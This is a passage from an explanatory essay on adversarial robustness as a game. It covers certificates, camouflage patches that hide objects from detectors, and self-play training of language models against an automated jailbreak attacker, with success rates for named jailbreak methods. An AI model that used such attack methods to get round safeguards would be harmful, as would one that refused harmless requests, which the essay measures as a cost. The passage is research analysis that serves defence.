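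For neural networks stored on a computer, the bound is finite but far too large to be useful. By the halving argument, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers. A network the size of AdvRush's, with 4.2 million weights of 32 bits each, could therefore have a dimension of up to 134 million. At that dimension, an error rate of 5% would require 2.7 billion training images, again ignoring constants. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, though the actual dimension may be lower. Another of their algorithms needs fewer training inputs for many classes of classifier, but its bound on the number of oracle calls grows exponentially.

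The oracle is an even bigger obstacle. Someone who knows the allowed attacks has to program them into it, even if the learner doesn't know them. Montasser and colleagues also point out that a perfect oracle is generally intractable even for simple sets of attacks. If the learner uses an imperfect attacker such as PGD instead, their guarantee covers only future attacks by that same attacker, and a stronger one could do far more damage.

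A different result in the same work covers novel attacks. If the defender can update the classifier after it is in use and learns the correct label whenever an attack succeeds, at most d attacks can succeed in total, however the attacker finds them. With a million cutoffs, that limit is about 20. The defender needs no list of attacks and no oracle, but some classifier in the class must still be right on every altered input. This might suit an online service that discovers its mistakes, but not a system in which the first mistake is catastrophic.

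### Certificates that need no attack search

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a classifier's prediction on a particular input. Randomized smoothing derives one from the random noise it adds, without searching for attacks. The certificate therefore covers attacks that nobody has tried, but only up to the stated size.

The choice of noise in smoothing depends on which changes the guarantee must cover. Montasser and colleagues name Gaussian noise as the choice for changes of limited Euclidean size. Smoothing therefore builds the limit into the classifier, whereas adversarial training needs only an attack program that stays within that limit.

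The guarantee weakens quickly as the changes get larger. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the formula of Pinot, Meunier and colleagues limits the loss of accuracy to 38 points for changes of Euclidean size 0.5, but the limit exceeds 90 points if the attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255. Accuracy might fall much less in practice, but a limit that high is not a useful guarantee.

A certificate can also supply the missing bound on ε. Suppose the strongest attack found leaves 57% accuracy and a certificate proves that no allowed attack leaves less than 45%. The defender then knows, without finding the best attack, that the search came within 12 percentage points of it.

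Separate certificates are less helpful for showing that a mixed defense beats its members. If the networks have certified accuracies c₁, c₂, …, the mixture is guaranteed at least their weighted average, which is never higher than the best of them. Proving a gain from mixing would require ruling out perturbations that fool several networks at once, and verifying a randomized set of classifiers in this way is NP-hard.

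### Camouflage patterns as attacks of another kind

Some attacks change a small part of the image by a large amount. Changing all 300 color values in a 10 × 10 pixel patch by half the range produces a perturbation with a Euclidean size of about 8.7, far too large for the smoothing formula to give a useful guarantee. Each change also exceeds the cap of 8/255, so an equilibrium computed under that cap provides no guarantee against this attack.

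Camouflage patterns designed to hide things from object detectors, which locate and name objects in an image, are attacks of this kind. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) tested patches digitally on airplanes in aerial images. It measured average precision (AP), which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. AP was 37.8% with a small camouflage patch and 94.0% with a random patch of the same size, so most of the camouflage patch's effect came from its pattern rather than from covering part of the airplane.

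In the same tests, a less colorful, less noticeable patch reduced AP by much less. The patches also lost some of their effect when conditions changed. Relative to random patches, one designed for a larger size reduced AP by 47 points at that size but by about 24 at the smaller size. Adhikari and colleagues did not test other detectors or printed patches.

Newer results show that a pattern can work on detectors it was not designed for. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organization Fraunhofer, put patterns resembling ordinary camouflage on the clothing of computer-generated people. It designed the patterns against one version of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, and tested them on several others. AP, measured from 0 to 1, fell by an average of about 0.37 compared with similar unoptimized patterns, and the drop ranged from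 0.18 to 0.51 across detectors.

This suggests that a random mixture of YOLO versions may add little protection, because the versions share much of the weakness. But the comparison covers only one family of detectors, and a mixture of more different designs might do better.

The effect was also fragile. Repainting the patterns in different colors removed almost all of it. Patterns designed for clothing reduced AP by only 0.04 to 0.07 when the researchers pasted them onto people in ordinary photographs. All the tests were digital. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes the patterns in its conclusion as indistinguishable from ordinary ones to a human observer, but it reports no test with observers.

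A pattern that hides an object may also reveal it. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a second detector to find the patches. On satellite images with ten patches from earlier research, it had an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines missed objects and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) This was an easy test, because the detector had trained on all ten patches.

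For a harder test, Van Etten made 24 new patches for vehicles in drone images and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The vehicle detector's average F1 was 0.55 without patches and 0.38 with them. The patch detector's average F1 was 0.68, which is 24% higher than the vehicle detector's without patches. Larger and less transparent patches hid vehicles better but were easier to detect.

The results for the other 14 patches show how a defense can handle some novel attacks and fail on others:

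| Patches | Average F1 of the patch detector |
|---|---|
| Ten used in training | 0.75 |
| Twelve others | 0.73 |
| Two that looked different | 0.13 and 0.12 |

The detector did almost as well on twelve patches it had not trained on as on its training patches. It missed the other two almost entirely, and one of those reduced vehicle detection more than any other patch in the set. Van Etten suggests that it missed them because they are black and white. A test on only the twelve would have suggested that the detector could recognize adversarial patches in general.

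None of these three camouflage studies computes an equilibrium. The Fraunhofer results already form a payoff table, with detectors as rows and patterns as columns, so solving a restricted game would take little extra work. Van Etten's defender could play a similar game with pairs of vehicle and patch detectors, as long as the payoff also counted false alarms. Double oracle would then add patterns like the last two as it found them. The final mixture would still depend on whether the search could find unfamiliar kinds of patterns.

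### Language models trained against an attacker

The rules are even harder to write down for language models, where an attack can be any text that gets a model to produce something harmful. Researchers have nevertheless proved that an equilibrium defender would be safe against any such text. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, which uses reinforcement learning to train one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request as the attacker and answers it as the defender, and a separate judge model rates the result.

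In this game, an unsafe answer earns the defender −1 and a safe answer at least 0. Suppose that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender to −1. The defender would then gain by switching to refusing every request, which earns at least 0, and this contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, in which case the equilibrium guarantees only that the average reward is not negative. A model that gave a perfect answer worth +1 half the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 the other half would average zero. A Nash equilibrium can include such behavior on a prompt that the attacker never sends.

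*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never uses. A refusal worth at least 0 is always available, so an optimal defender never gives an answer worth less than 0. The theorem is correct, but its guarantee follows almost directly from the assumption that the defender responds optimally everywhere. Finding the best response to every possible prompt is at least as hard as making the model safe.

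The Nash argument also gives a result for approximate equilibria. Let V be the current average reward and R the average reward on the worst prompt. The defender could gain at least −V by always refusing, and the attacker could gain V − R by always sending the worst prompt. If exploitability is η, these gains add up to no more than η, so

−V + (V − R) ≤ η, and therefore R ≥ −η.

A small exploitability would thus rule out a very low average reward on any prompt. But measuring it requires finding the best possible attack on a language model, which neither group can do. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues say that their stricter equilibrium is generally intractable to compute, and they approximate it by training the attacker and the defender in turn.

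The practical version of Self-RedTeam also penalizes the defender for refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues treat this as a constraint on the defender and argue that the theorem still applies. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses every request, which the constraint rules out. The proof can be repaired if some permitted defender answers every harmless request safely and refuses the rest. In either case, the judge model determines what counts as safe, so the guarantee doesn't cover unsafe answers that the judge labels safe.

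The results after training are far from the zero failures that the theorems describe. Wen and colleagues compared both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by 2026 standards. The table shows the share of requests for which each attack succeeded. All the attacks except the first use automated methods to rewrite harmful requests.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
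| Request left unchanged | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| X-Teaming, over several turns | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

Both methods lowered every figure, which is evidence of protection against attacks from outside training. But the protection varied widely, with MAGIC cutting GCG's success by about three-quarters and X-Teaming's by only a tenth. X-Teaming counts as successful if any of ten strategies works, so it also benefits from repeated attempts. An attacker who adapted to the finished model could probably do better than these standard attacks.

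In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the defender's answers to its own training attacker were harmless almost 100% of the time by the end of training, but X-Teaming, a different attack, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of requests against the three Qwen models they trained.

Training against an adapting opponent had some benefits over training against fixed attacks. On a 14-billion-parameter model, adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 37% of the time after self-play and 51% after training on fixed attacks, with the same additional training in both cases. On another collection, attacks succeeded about 10% of the time after either method. The attackers differed more clearly. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30%.

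The main benefit of the full MAGIC method over training against a fixed attacker was fewer unnecessary refusals. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 12.7% of the time against the model trained with a fixed attacker, and 19.8% of the time against the model trained with the full method. But in a separate test of harmless requests, the fixed-attacker model answered only 81%, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

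Neither method keeps a payoff table or trains against an equilibrium mixture of earlier opponents, so neither has double oracle's protection against cycles. Wen and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training and found that the results gradually stabilized, which they interpret as reaching an equilibrium. But the comparison includes only attackers from MAGIC's own training, and the outside attacks in the table above still succeeded between 11% and 85% of the time.
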